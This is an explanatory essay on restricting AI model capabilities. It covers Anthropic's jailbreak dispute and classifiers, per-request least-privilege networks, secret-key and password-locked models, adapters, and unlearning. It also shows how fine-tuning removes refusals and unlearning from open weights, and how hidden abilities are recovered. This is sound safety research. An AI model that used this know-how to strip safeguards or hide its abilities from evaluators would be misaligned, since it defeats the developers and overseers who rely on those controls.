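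A person familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had been overconfident and had dismissed the finding as an isolated case. The person said the company should have repaired the safeguards or paused access, and that doing either would have prevented the controls.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that this technique gave attackers little, and outsiders could check it by running the other models. But the officials were also deciding how far to trust the safeguards, and a harmless bypass can signal a more serious one. They would have needed to know how far the technique extended, and testing the same few flaws on other models does not establish that. Even so, suspending a model for everyone is a drastic response to that uncertainty.

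Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The company says researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. But the new classifier blocked more harmless requests during routine programming, and users had already complained that Fable was too restrictive, according to The Decoder.

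Two months later, Anthropic relaxed its rules in a closely related area. Fable 5.1 lets anyone search for flaws in source code. It still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, because attackers often lack the source code and defenders usually have it. The change suggests that some of the work blocked in June did not need blocking, though Anthropic may not have been able to know that at the time.

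Anthropic has also begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common scale for judging jailbreaks. The proposed scale asks four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily can someone find it?

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score low on the first. A scale agreed on in advance might have shortened the argument in June, but the companies drafting it would still be judging their own products.

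### Who decides who qualifies

The principle of least privilege doesn't specify who should judge what a user needs. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, an airline could decide which of its staff saw the passenger list because it owned the list and employed the staff. But Anthropic is deciding which people around the world may use an ability that could protect hospitals or help someone attack them.

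A private company has its own interests in that judgement. One of Fable's classifiers blocks work on building frontier AI systems, which Anthropic's competitors also build. Anthropic says it doesn't want to speed up developers who may lack adequate safeguards. That concern is legitimate, but the restriction would be commercially convenient even if there were no danger.

Smaller applicants may also have trouble getting access. Project Glasswing began with large technology, security and financial firms, and when Fable 5 launched, Anthropic had no clear timetable for opening Mythos to a wider group of vetted users (Axios). Moussouris objects to any restriction on using AI to find flaws, arguing that defenders will not keep up with attackers unless every model can help with this work. Claude Security and the new rule on source code partly answer this objection because they help unvetted defenders.

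Letting a government decide has problems too. One person familiar with the June events described them to Axios as "a de-facto licensing regime", and an official said that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. A licensing system needs at least published criteria and a way to appeal. In June, according to a source at Anthropic, the company initially got 90 minutes' notice and no details of the threat.

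Anthropic now calls for regulation that applies equally to all developers of the most advanced models. A public body could set the criteria for access while companies run the checks. This would separate the decision about who qualifies from those companies' commercial interests, but it would not make the classifiers more accurate.

### What stays in the weights

Withholding an ability from users doesn't remove it from the model. When Fable sends a question about attacking a computer to Opus 4.8, Fable's weights still encode everything that makes Mythos good at such attacks. If the classifier misses the next such question, the full ability is available immediately, without further training.

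Anthropic relies on this when it gives Mythos to defenders. The company needs only one model, and can move a user from one row of the access matrix to another without training. A user who sees only the answers cannot fine-tune the weights unless the owner sells that as a service. They could still collect answers to train another model, so one of the classifiers checks for such attempts.

These limits apply only while the owner controls how the model is run. Some of Claude's safeguards come from training, which teaches the model to decline certain requests, so a copy of the weights would include them. It would not include the classifiers, the fallback to Opus or the list of approved users, which would stay on Anthropic's servers. In its assessment of biological risks, Anthropic acknowledges that a determined and well-resourced state might have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos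 5's unprotected abilities, for example by stealing the weights.

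## Switching off part of a model's computation for each request

Anthropic uses classifiers to decide whether Fable 5 may answer a request, but if they miss a dangerous one, the full model answers it. *No More, No Less* (Rauba, Seputis et al., 2026) proposes limiting the model as well. For each request, the code that runs the model would switch off part of the model's computation, so a user who got past the other safeguards would reach only a weaker model. The weights would stay the same, and the next request could use all of them.

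Applying least privilege in this way requires a definition of privilege inside a language model. Here it means the internal computation that the model can reach while it produces an answer. Lowering the privilege is supposed to make a result impossible to compute, whereas a model that refuses a request could still compute the result it withholds.

### Monitor, allocator and enforcer

The design has three parts. A monitor collects signals about each request, such as its wording, the user's role or the model's uncertainty. An allocator uses the signals to choose a privilege setting, *g*. An enforcer then runs the model at that setting.

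Suppose *r*(*x*, *y*) scores the answer *y* to a request *x* between 0 and 1, and the operator requires an average score of at least *u*₀. The allocator should then

minimize E[*g*(*x*)] subject to E[*r*(*x*, *y*)] ≥ *u*₀,

where E is the average over all requests. In words, it should use as little privilege on average as will still give good enough answers.

Keeping the average setting low is a weaker restriction than Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of least privilege, which applies to every program and every user. If an allocator gives 99 requests a setting of 10 and one request a setting of 1,000, the average is only about 20, even if that one request came from an attacker. For containment, an operator would also need a maximum setting for each user.

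### Dropping components

A language model does most of its work by multiplying lists of numbers by tables of weights, called matrices. Rauba and colleagues replace a matrix *W* with the product of two others, *B* and *A*, which they can cut short:

*W*(*g*) = *B*_g *A*_g

Here *B*_g is the first *g* columns of *B*, and *A*_g is the first *g* rows of *A*. Each column and its matching row make up one component, so *g* is the number of components in use. The components are nested, so *g* = 5 uses the same four components as *g* = 4, plus one more. At the highest *g*, the product *B*_g *A*_g closely matches the original matrix.

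A real matrix has hundreds or thousands of components, but two are enough to show the effect. With semicolons separating the rows, let

*B* = [2 1; 2 −1] and *A* = [1 1; 1 −1].

The full product is the sum of two components:

*W*(2) = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1] = [3 1; 1 3]

Setting *g* to 1 drops the second component and leaves *W*(1) = [2 2; 2 2]. The table shows what each version does to three inputs.

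| Input | Output at *g* = 2 | Output at *g* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
| (0, 1) | (1, 3) | (2, 2) |
| (1, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) |

With one component, the matrix's output depends only on the sum of the two input numbers, so the first two inputs produce the same output however the request is worded. The one-component version is still a two-by-two matrix, so the rest of the model can run unchanged.

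However, language models usually also have a bypass that carries numbers around each layer, so a later layer may still receive the difference. Rauba and colleagues accept that reducing one layer may not remove an ability entirely, and they don't assume that any component corresponds to a particular ability.

The comparison with access rights is therefore loose. Giving a program permission to read a second file does not change what it can read in the first, whereas adding a component changes the matrix's existing outputs, as the table shows. A higher setting should usually give better answers, but the formula does not guarantee that the model can still do everything it could at a lower one.

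Cutting components from an ordinary model makes it fail badly, because it was trained to use all of them together. The model is therefore fine-tuned first. Each step trains it at the full setting and at one randomly chosen lower setting, so that it degrades gradually as *g* falls.

### Tests on small models

The researchers tested the idea on Pythia-1B, which has about a billion weights, and on two other small models. One task was to decide whether every bracket in a string had a match. Low settings were enough for short strings, but accuracy fell on long, deeply nested ones.

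They then compared ways of choosing *g*. The results below are for Pythia-1B on the bracket task, averaged over accuracy targets of 80%, 90% and 95%.

| Allocation rule | Accuracy | Average components used |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the maximum | 99% | 2,048 |
| Always use the minimum | 87% | 128 |
| Use one setting chosen in advance | 91% | 469 |
| Raise *g* step by step while the model is uncertain | 90% | 240 |
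| Go straight to the maximum if the model is uncertain | 90% | 315 |

Raising *g* step by step used about 12% of the maximum privilege, though the model had to process difficult strings several times. However, a rule based on uncertainty does not control access, because the allocator would give the user more of the model for a difficult question even if that question were forbidden. In these experiments the allocator's only input was the prompt, and it had no information about who had sent it.

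The number of components is also a poor measure of ability. Llama-3.2-1B, a model of similar size, still scored between 96% and 98% on the three tasks with 6% of its components. An operator who switched off the other 94% would have barely reduced the model's ability to do those tasks.

Another experiment tested whether a low setting removes an ability or only hides it. The researchers instructed Pythia-1B not to solve the bracket problem and to write a poem about the moon instead. They then trained a probe, a simple program, to recover the answer from the model's internal numbers. With 512 components or more, the probe was nearly as accurate as the model normally was, so the model was still computing the answer even though it did not output it. With 64 or fewer, the probe did little better than chance.

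This is good evidence that a low setting does more than a refusal, at least for brackets. But the probe was simple and read only the last layer, so a better one might have found something this one missed.

### Suppressing chemistry and biology

A single setting for the whole model would weaken all its abilities, so the researchers gave separate settings to different parts of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion weights, to suppress particular subjects. They first reduced one part at a time and measured the model's scores on multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry, computer science, mathematics and physics. Most reductions made little difference, but a few lowered the scores in particular subjects.

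A search program then combined up to nine reductions to find low scores in the chosen subjects, heavily penalizing any combination that lowered another subject's score by more than one percentage point. It found settings that suppressed chemistry alone, and others that suppressed both chemistry and biology, with little loss in the other subjects.

Rauba and colleagues call the evidence for selective control overwhelming, which seems too strong. Kimi K3 has about 5,600 times as many weights as the model they tested. The test also covered whole school subjects, whereas an operator would want to block a few dangerous uses of chemistry and keep the rest. Many different combinations of reductions worked, perhaps because answering a chemistry question depends on many parts of the model and damage to any of several spoils the answer. If so, much of the knowledge could survive in the parts that still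 work.

The paper argues in one place that repeated questions cannot recover a suppressed ability unless the allocator raises *g*, but it acknowledges in its impact statement that adaptive prompting or fine-tuning may do so. It presents the method as one control among several, not as a safety guarantee.

### A secret key in the prompt

In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer certain questions only if the prompt contained a secret key of ten random tokens, the small units of text that a model reads. The method works like a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes a model's behaviour, except that the model's owner plants it and gives the key to authorized users.

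The training data paired each protected question with a detailed answer and a refusal. Training favoured the detailed answer if the key was present and the refusal if it was not. In a test on medical questions, a version of Llama 3 answered or refused correctly 99.8% of the time. Its general abilities barely changed.

Finer control was harder in a second test, where the models had to protect facts about 20 of 200 invented authors while answering questions about the others. The Llama 3 version made the right choice 94.8% of the time, but a model that answered everything would have scored 90.9%. Based on the reported error rates, the Llama 3 version answered roughly one in ten protected questions when it had no key, while a larger Llama 2 model answered about one in 100.

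The models refused every protected question when the researchers tried wrong keys. Guessing the right key is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁵ keys of this length. But an attacker who can get the model to ignore its training does not need the key, because the model itself enforces the restriction and the key is only part of its input text.

All authorized users also share a single key. If it leaks, the owner can't simply change it like a password, because the model has learned that particular key. Liu and colleagues list the fixed key and the limit of two access levels among the method's weaknesses.

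Khan's *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* describes a method that supports a separate key for each role. If a request lacks the right key, code that runs just before the model's last step scrambles the model's internal numbers, so it cannot produce a useful answer. This makes the key harder to bypass through prompting, but anyone who controls the code can remove the scrambling.

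### A separate adapter for each group

An organization can instead keep sensitive knowledge out of the main model. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) groups an organization's documents by who may read them and trains a separate adapter on each group. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how the main model behaves. For each question, the software looks for the most relevant adapter among those the user is allowed to access.

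In one example, a cardiologist and a member of a hospital's finance office both ask a model what an average cardiac visit costs. The model can use patients' payments to answer the cardiologist. It answers the finance office using payroll and supplies data, without the adapter trained on patient records.

The researchers tested this on pages from 21 websites, with one adapter per website. The models had to predict the second half of each page from the first. The table gives their perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

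| Main model | With the site's adapter available | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 4.2 | 16.1 |
| Gemma | 3.1 | 68.0 |
| Llama 2 | 2.4 | 15.2 |
| Mistral | 1.9 | 28.2 |

Blocking the adapter made the pages much harder for the model to predict. If the organization later has to delete a document, it needs to retrain only one adapter, which in these experiments had less than 0.1% as many weights as the main model.

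*Permissioned LLMs* (Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) defines when such a system enforces access correctly. Each user is allowed to see certain data domains, such as finance or patient records, and every answer to that user must use only the weights trained on those domains and the weights common to everyone. This is much easier to check than whether an answer's text reveals restricted information.

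They also propose a measure called access advantage, which compares the model's performance on data a user may see with its performance on data the user may not see. A large gap suggests that the separation works, but the measure is an average and could hide a few serious leaks. The researchers themselves argue that protection that works only with some probability is not good enough for access control.

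Some users need several domains at once. The system can switch on several adapters, merge them, or use one trained in advance on the combined data. Training one for every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten domains have 1,023 possible combinations. Merging takes less compute, but adapters can interfere with each other. *PermDoRA* (2026) studies this interference and compares merging with running each adapter separately and averaging the results. Running them separately takes longer with every added domain. *AC-LoRA* also keeps a separate adapter for each restricted dataset, and selects adapters by both the user's permissions and their similarity to the question.

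### Larger modules

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to much larger parts of a model. The FlexOlmo model is a mixture of experts, which has several alternative modules, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. Each data owner takes a copy of a public model, freezes its weights and trains one new expert beside it. The owners then combine their experts without sharing their data.

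Only an owner's expert learns from that owner's data, so removing the expert removes everything the model learned from it. When the researchers removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news, but its other scores hardly changed. Their largest version, with 37 billion weights, combined a public expert with seven others and averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model.

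The guarantee covers data, which is not quite the same as an ability. On mathematics, the public model scored 8.2 and the combined model 48.5, so most of the skill came from the added experts. But an expert trained on educational texts scored 13.6 by itself, so removing the mathematics expert would not remove all mathematical ability. Removing the mathematics expert might also weaken other skills, because it did much better than the public model on a general reasoning test. An operator who wants to withhold an ability has to find every module that contributes to it.

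In *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026), the modules form during training, without anyone sorting the data by subject. The model has 128 experts, and all the tokens in a training document have to share a limited pool of them, which encourages experts to specialize in topics. Keeping only the 25% of experts most relevant to a subject lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and keeping 12.5% lowered it by about three. The same reductions lowered the accuracy of an ordinary mixture-of-experts model by 10 and 15 points.

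These results show that a small part of the model can do the permitted job. For containment, an operator also needs to know what that part can't do. For example, a module chosen for biology might still answer chemistry questions. EMO also lacks FlexOlmo's guarantee, because none of its experts corresponds to a single known dataset.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to store knowledge of one subject in designated weights of an ordinary model. Developers direct what the model learns from biology texts into those weights and then erase them. In a test on Wikipedia, this removed biology with less damage to other knowledge than leaving out the biology articles did. It also worked better when some biology texts were mislabelled, because the model still tended to store their biology in the designated weights.

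### Why tasks are hard to separate

*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that dividing a model's weights by privilege is impractical, because restricted knowledge and general abilities are too entangled to separate without harming the model. Its method instead adjusts the model's internal representations according to the user's permissions. *Permit* (2026) also intervenes in these representations.

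Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) proved a related limit in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*. They consider someone who wants a company to analyse a photo without learning anything unnecessary from it. Instead of the photo *X*, the user sends a representation *Z*, a list of numbers that a model computes from the photo. The company should be able to use *Z* to work out the answer to one task, *Y*, such as whether the person in the photo is smiling.

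The company will inevitably learn whatever *Y* itself reveals. The researchers therefore ask how much *Z* adds. For any other attribute *S*, let *P*(*S* | *Y*) be the chance of guessing *S* correctly from *Y*, and *P*(*S* | *Z*, *Y*) the chance of guessing it from both. The representation satisfies least privilege with parameter *γ* if, for every possible *S*,

*P*(*S* | *Z*, *Y*) / *P*(*S* | *Y*) ≤ 2^*γ*.

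A *γ* of zero would mean that *Z* reveals nothing beyond the answer. The usefulness of *Z* has a similar measure:

*I*(*Y*; *Z*) = log₂(chance of guessing *Y* with *Z* / chance of guessing *Y* without it).

The theorem applies when every answer has some chance of being right for every photo. In that case, *Z* cannot both satisfy least privilege with parameter *γ* and have *I*(*Y*; *Z*) > *γ*, so it leaks at least as much about some other attribute as it reveals about its task. For example, if *Z* raises the chance of correctly guessing whether someone is smiling from 50% to 90%, a factor of 1.8, it must raise the chance of correctly guessing some other attribute by at least that factor.

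In the researchers' experiments on 13,143 photos of faces, the numbers a model had learned to use for detecting smiles (its representation) also helped to predict whether the photo's label said the person was white. In all 12 tasks they tried, the representation leaked more about at least one other attribute than it contributed to its own task. Training the model to hide the attribute that leaked most made another attribute easier to infer.

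The limit does not apply if the photo fully determines the answer, because the person can then compute the answer and send only that. But people may disagree about whether someone is smiling, and a sentence can usually continue in more than one way.

The theorem rules out a useful representation that serves one uncertain task and reveals nothing else. A developer who suppresses chemistry should therefore expect the remaining computation to be useful for more than the permitted tasks. But the theorem is about information in a representation, so it does not prove that a model's chemistry abilities cannot be switched off. The attribute that leaks may also be unimportant, so the developer has to test for the particular abilities that would be dangerous.

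The limit matters most if someone can read the model's internal numbers, as a weight holder can.

### Who sets *g*

In Jayaraman and colleagues' design, the system around the model checks who the user is, looks up which domains they may use and attaches that list to each question. The user cannot see or change the list. A host could similarly cap *g* for each account, and no prompt could then raise it above that cap.

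If the allocator has to infer a user's purpose from the prompt, it faces the same difficulty as Anthropic's classifiers, and switching off computation does not make its decision more accurate. Starting every request at a low setting would help, in line with Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to begin with no access and add permissions.

A host would also need to restrict which settings any one user can obtain, because a user could combine answers from different settings. If one account could use a setting with chemistry switched off and, at another time, one with biology switched off, its owner could ask for the biological part of a task under the first and the chemical part under the second, then put the answers together.

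None of these limits constrains someone who has the model's weights. The model is designed to recover its full abilities at the highest setting, so anyone who controls the code can restore them by changing *g*. This lets a host easily lift the restriction for an authorized user, but a thief can lift it just as easily on a stolen copy.

The table compares what a weight holder would have under each design.

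| Design | Where the withheld knowledge is | Can the developer release the model without it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nested components | In the main weights | Only by deleting components for everyone |
| SudoLM | In the main weights | No |
| AdapterSwap and Permissioned LLMs | In separate adapters | Yes |
| FlexOlmo | In separate experts | Yes |

The first row has an exception. A model running at a low setting does not need the unused columns and rows, so a developer could delete them before releasing the weights. Changing *g* would not bring them back, so the released model would be permanently weaker, and authorized users would need a different copy.

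If the developer never ships a module, someone who holds the rest of the model's weights cannot restore it by changing the code. For example, a hospital could give a partner the main model but withhold the adapter trained on patient records. The partner could train a new adapter but could not reconstruct the records without another source. Withholding a chemistry module gives weaker protection, because anyone can train a replacement on published textbooks.

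## Removing an ability from the weights, and training it back

A developer who removes an ability before releasing a model's weights has to consider how hard it would be for others to restore it. If the ability is only suppressed, the weights still encode it, and someone who has them can often bring it back with very little training. Teaching the model an ability that the weights don't encode takes suitable material and much more training.

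A model that lacks an ability can look the same from outside as one trained not to show it. Suppose two models fail every question in Portuguese. One never saw the language in training. The other learned it from millions of pages, and its developer then trained it to answer in gibberish. An examiner who only asks questions will give both a zero. If the examiner fine-tunes each on a dozen Portuguese sentences, the second will probably become fluent, while the first will pick up a few phrases.

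*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) defines a measure that separates the two cases. Let *L*ᵢ be the model's error on training example *i*, and *L*\* the error it still makes on new examples once training has finished. The excess description length is the total

Σ (*L*ᵢ − *L*\*),

which measures how much generally useful information the model absorbed. As an invented example, suppose two models start with an error of 3 bits per example and end with an error of 1 bit. One gets there after a single example, so it has absorbed about 2 bits. The other improves steadily over 1,000 examples and absorbs about 1,000 bits. The first model almost certainly had the ability already. *Bits That Count*, which uses the same measure, reports that a few bits from one example can often unlock much of a model's best performance if the ability is already there.

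Many real cases fall in between. A model that never saw a virology paper may still know enough general biology to learn virology quickly.

### How fine-tuning changes the weights

Fine-tuning repeats one step many times. The model predicts each token in a batch of training text, and the software computes a loss, a number that grows as the model gives the correct tokens less probability. The software then works out the gradient, which is how fast the loss would change if each weight increased slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

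*w* ← *w* − *η* × (gradient for *w*)

Here *η* is the step size. A weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 becomes 0.48 when *η* is 0.01. Fine-tuning uses the same kind of step as the original training, but it starts from weights that already encode a great deal instead of from random ones.

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, so people often train a low-rank update instead. They leave a matrix *W* as it is and add the product of two thin matrices:

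*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 values. At rank 16, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, so training adjusts only 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 values, or 0.8% of the matrix. (Nested least-privilege networks replace the matrix with a similar product instead of adding one to it.) Whatever the input, the update can only add a mixture of 16 fixed patterns to the matrix's output. This limits what training can teach the model, but it may be enough if the rest of the model already encodes the ability.

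A suppressed ability is easy to restore. If a developer suppressed it by adding a small change *D* to a weight matrix, subtracting *D* would restore the original matrix exactly, and would take no more numbers than adding it did. Someone who has the weights doesn't know *D*, but training only has to find a change with a similar effect to subtracting it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding by Jain and colleagues that fine-tuning rarely alters a model's underlying abilities and typically puts a thin "wrapper" on top of them.

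In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway and colleagues (2025) measured how few weights need training to elicit an ability. They fully fine-tuned models on a task, then tested how much of the improvement they could get by training only a small number of randomly chosen weights. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the improvement. Recovering 95% took between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of weights, which is still fewer than a rank-16 update trains in one matrix. The pattern held across tasks, model families and model sizes.

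These figures count trained weights, and a developer might still need many examples to find the right values for them. Also, nobody had tried to hide the tasks.

### Password-locked models

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) hid abilities in models to test how well training could recover them. They trained a model to perform at full strength if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In the programming case, a model with 7 billion weights learned to write code as badly as one with 1 billion when the prompt came without the password. They then fine-tuned the locked model without the password and measured how much of the hidden performance came back.

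If the task called for a long answer, such as a program or a mathematical solution, one good example was often enough to recover most of the ability. Training on 512 examples was not much better than training on four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because the letter of the correct answer contains much less information than a whole program.

Fine-tuning on one kind of problem also revealed hidden performance on others, even some that the researchers had locked with a different password. Someone who has the weights may therefore not need examples of the ability they want to recover.

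Results were worse when the examples were often wrong or the model couldn't imitate them well. This matters for abilities beyond those of any available expert, because nobody could write the examples. But if someone could recognize a good answer and the model's initial attempts were reasonable, rewarding good answers still recovered most of the hidden performance.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) later tested several ways of revealing password-locked abilities. According to its summary, fine-tuning worked best and some prompting methods worked fairly well.

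SudoLM's secret key works in much the same way, and someone who has the weights probably wouldn't need it either. Greenblatt and colleagues used models that were small by today's standards and had simple locks, so the results are best read as a warning about locks not designed to withstand training.

### Refusals and unlearning

The most familiar restriction in the weights is refusal training, in which a developer rewards the model for declining certain requests. This changes when the model uses an ability but leaves the ability largely intact, so refusal training need not weaken other skills much, and it is easy to undo. O'Brien and colleagues report that safety fine-tuning and similar methods have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning.

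OpenAI's researchers confirmed this on gpt-oss, the open-weight model the company released in August 2025. Further training brought its refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% while preserving its scores on general tests such as graduate-level science questions (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge the model would need to answer. In one method, circuit breaking, training keeps the model's internal values as they were on harmless text, but on restricted text pushes them towards values orthogonal (at right angles) to the old ones. Later layers can't use the new values as they used the old ones, so the model's answers on the restricted subject become incoherent.

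O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking lowered a model's scores on restricted biology about as much as leaving the subject out of its training, and both methods had little effect on other scores. But the protection quickly disappeared when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, not selected for biology. Circuit breaking trains low-rank updates at several layers and leaves the original matrices in place, much like the change *D* above, so it isn't surprising that a little training can cancel its effect.

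A company that innocently adapts such a model to its own documents could therefore remove the restriction without noticing.

### Training against tampering

Developers can also prepare a model for the attack. In tamper-resistant training, they simulate a weight holder's fine-tuning, check how much of the ability comes back, and adjust the starting weights so that less of it returns next time. If *θ* stands for the weights, *a*(*θ*) for the weights after an attack *a*, and *H* for the model's skill at the forbidden task, the developer looks for a *θ* that keeps

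*H*(*a*(*θ*)) low for every attack *a* in a set *A*,

while the model remains useful for everything else.

The set *A* contains only attacks that the developer thought of and was able to simulate, but someone who has the weights can choose a different dataset, a different step size or more training. As with Anderson's break-in tests, surviving the simulated attacks does not show that the model is secure.

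In practice the method has been disappointing. O'Brien and colleagues decided against using the best-known version, TAR, because it was delicate and took a lot of computation. In earlier tests, it had held up poorly against fine-tuning and made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. Latent adversarial training, a related method that needs less computation, disturbs the numbers the model computes as it runs during training, instead of simulating changes to its weights. Combined with circuit breaking, it performed about as well overall as circuit breaking alone, with somewhat better resistance to some hostile prompts.

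O'Brien and colleagues write that several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer can consistently undo existing tamper-resistance methods. These methods all start with a model that has already learned the forbidden material and try to make that material hard to reach.

### Erasing designated weights

A developer can plan for the removal during the original training. The method in *Beyond Data Filtering*, from researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, reserves some weights for the unwanted subject and sets them to zero afterwards. To do this, the developer sorts the training text into three groups:

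| Text | What happens during training |
|---|---|
| Clearly on the restricted subject | Only the reserved weights change |
| Clearly on other subjects | The software switches the reserved weights off, and the others learn to work without them |
| Uncertain | All weights can change |

The main test used a model with 254 million weights. The reserved part of each layer was one of its 32 attention heads, which move information between tokens, and 64 of its 4,096 hidden units.

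Sorting is never perfect, so the uncertain group will include some text on the restricted subject. To measure how much knowledge from that text ends up outside the reserved weights, the researchers trained small models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to delete the Spanish. In one run they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After deletion, the model performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Larger models leaked less, although the largest in this test had only 64 million weights.

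The researchers then tried to teach biology back to the model they had deleted it from. They measured how much biology text the model needed to match one that had never lost the subject.

| Removal method | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 50 | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Leaving out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
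| Erasing designated weights | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the original dataset's 3.7 billion tokens, or roughly 137 million tokens. Recovering the ability that unlearning had hidden took about a tenth of that amount, while the models in the last two rows needed about two-thirds. Needing two-thirds is close to learning the subject from the beginning, as one would expect if the ability was largely absent.

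Reaching the same general performance took 5% to 6% more computation. The researchers describe their experiments as a proof of concept. They measured how well the models predicted text about biology, which may not reflect how well a model would perform a dangerous task.

Unlike filtering, this method produces two models from one training run. The developer can keep the version with the reserved weights for vetted users and release the version without them.

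### Leaving material out of the training data

Filtering the training data is the simplest way to keep an ability out of a model, because the model is never trained on the text that would teach it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each.

Their filter first searched each document for words from a list of specialized biology terms. More than 90% of documents contained too few to need further checks. The stricter version removed all the others. In the milder version, a small classifier checked some of those others and could return the harmless ones to the training data. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

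The researchers measured the result with a public set of questions about biology that is related to weapons but relatively harmless. Many of the questions were easy to guess. Always choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer without reading them. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version that did not show them the options side by side. Their scores in other subjects did not appear to drop.

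The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, more than ten times as much as the earlier safeguards had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary text did not change their knowledge of the restricted subject.

Step counts from different experiments are hard to compare. Ten thousand steps is almost 30 times as many as the 350 in the Wikipedia experiment, but it involved only about 3.3 times as many tokens, because each of the 350 steps used far more text. The models and subjects also differed, so the table is a rough guide.

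| Method | The ability afterwards | Retraining withstood | Cost to other skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Suppressed | A few dozen steps at most | Little loss of ability |
| Unlearning | Mostly suppressed | 50 steps, 13 million tokens | Minor |
| Tamper-resistant training | Mostly suppressed | Up to several hundred steps | Less fluent, worse at unrelated tasks |
| Erasing designated weights | Largely absent | 350 steps, 92 million tokens | 5–6% more computing |
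| Filtering | Largely absent | 10,000 steps, 300 million tokens | None observed |

Even the last row does not represent a large amount of training. O'Brien and colleagues' attack ran for about 17 hours on two chips, and they point out that anyone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run many more. They expect good training material to be the main obstacle. The question set and accompanying texts reportedly cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. It is unknown how much of it an attacker would need.

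Filtering also removes useful knowledge. *Beyond Data Filtering* reports that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier is set to catch 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A developer can accept that loss if the flagged documents are a small part of the data, but the loss falls mainly on biologists, and scores on broad tests may not reveal it.

The researchers also tried teaching models false biology, on the theory that a false belief would be harder to replace than missing knowledge. Adding this training to filtering gave no convincing benefit, and training on the false documents often raised the models' scores on the restricted questions. The researchers suspect that the documents helped the models guess.

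Filtering training data seems to work for precise knowledge but less well for general behaviour. Other researchers found that removing rude and abusive text sometimes made models easier to provoke. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs specific documents to learn specialized science, but not to be rude or comply with a harmful request.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

A model that has never learned a fact can still use it if somebody puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and asked them with and without a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage.

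Circuit breaking, by contrast, did not withstand fine-tuning, but it made models bad at using restricted biology even when they were given a passage containing the answer. Models with both safeguards resisted a wider range of attacks than models with either alone. No combination of safeguards withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and such a passage.

A filtered model that answers from a passage in its prompt is less of a concern if the passage contains everything the user needs, because the user could have read it without the model. Greenblatt and colleagues make a similar distinction when they define what a model can do. A prompt that asks for a professional translation reveals an ability the model already has, while a prompt that includes a French dictionary supplies part of that ability. The risk is greater when the model adds something to the text, for example by combining ten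 papers or explaining one that the user can't follow, and filtering biology papers out of the training data does not remove the general reading skill this takes.

This weakness can be useful on a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the owner could filter a subject out of the training data, keep the relevant documents in a database, and let only trusted users' requests reach that database. An enforcement point could then refuse access to the knowledge. But anyone who holds the weights can connect the model to any documents they have.

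### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested what a capable attacker could train it to do. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars, who could not build such a model from scratch but could train an existing one much further. They took the attacker's role themselves, using OpenAI's best training methods to make the larger gpt-oss model as good as possible at biology and computer attacks.

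Biology scores rose substantially on many tests. The released model scored zero on one set of sensitive questions because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model scored above the estimated expert level. Most of the gain came from removing refusals and letting the model browse the web. The model remained below human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, which requires more than willingness to answer, even after training designed for that purpose.

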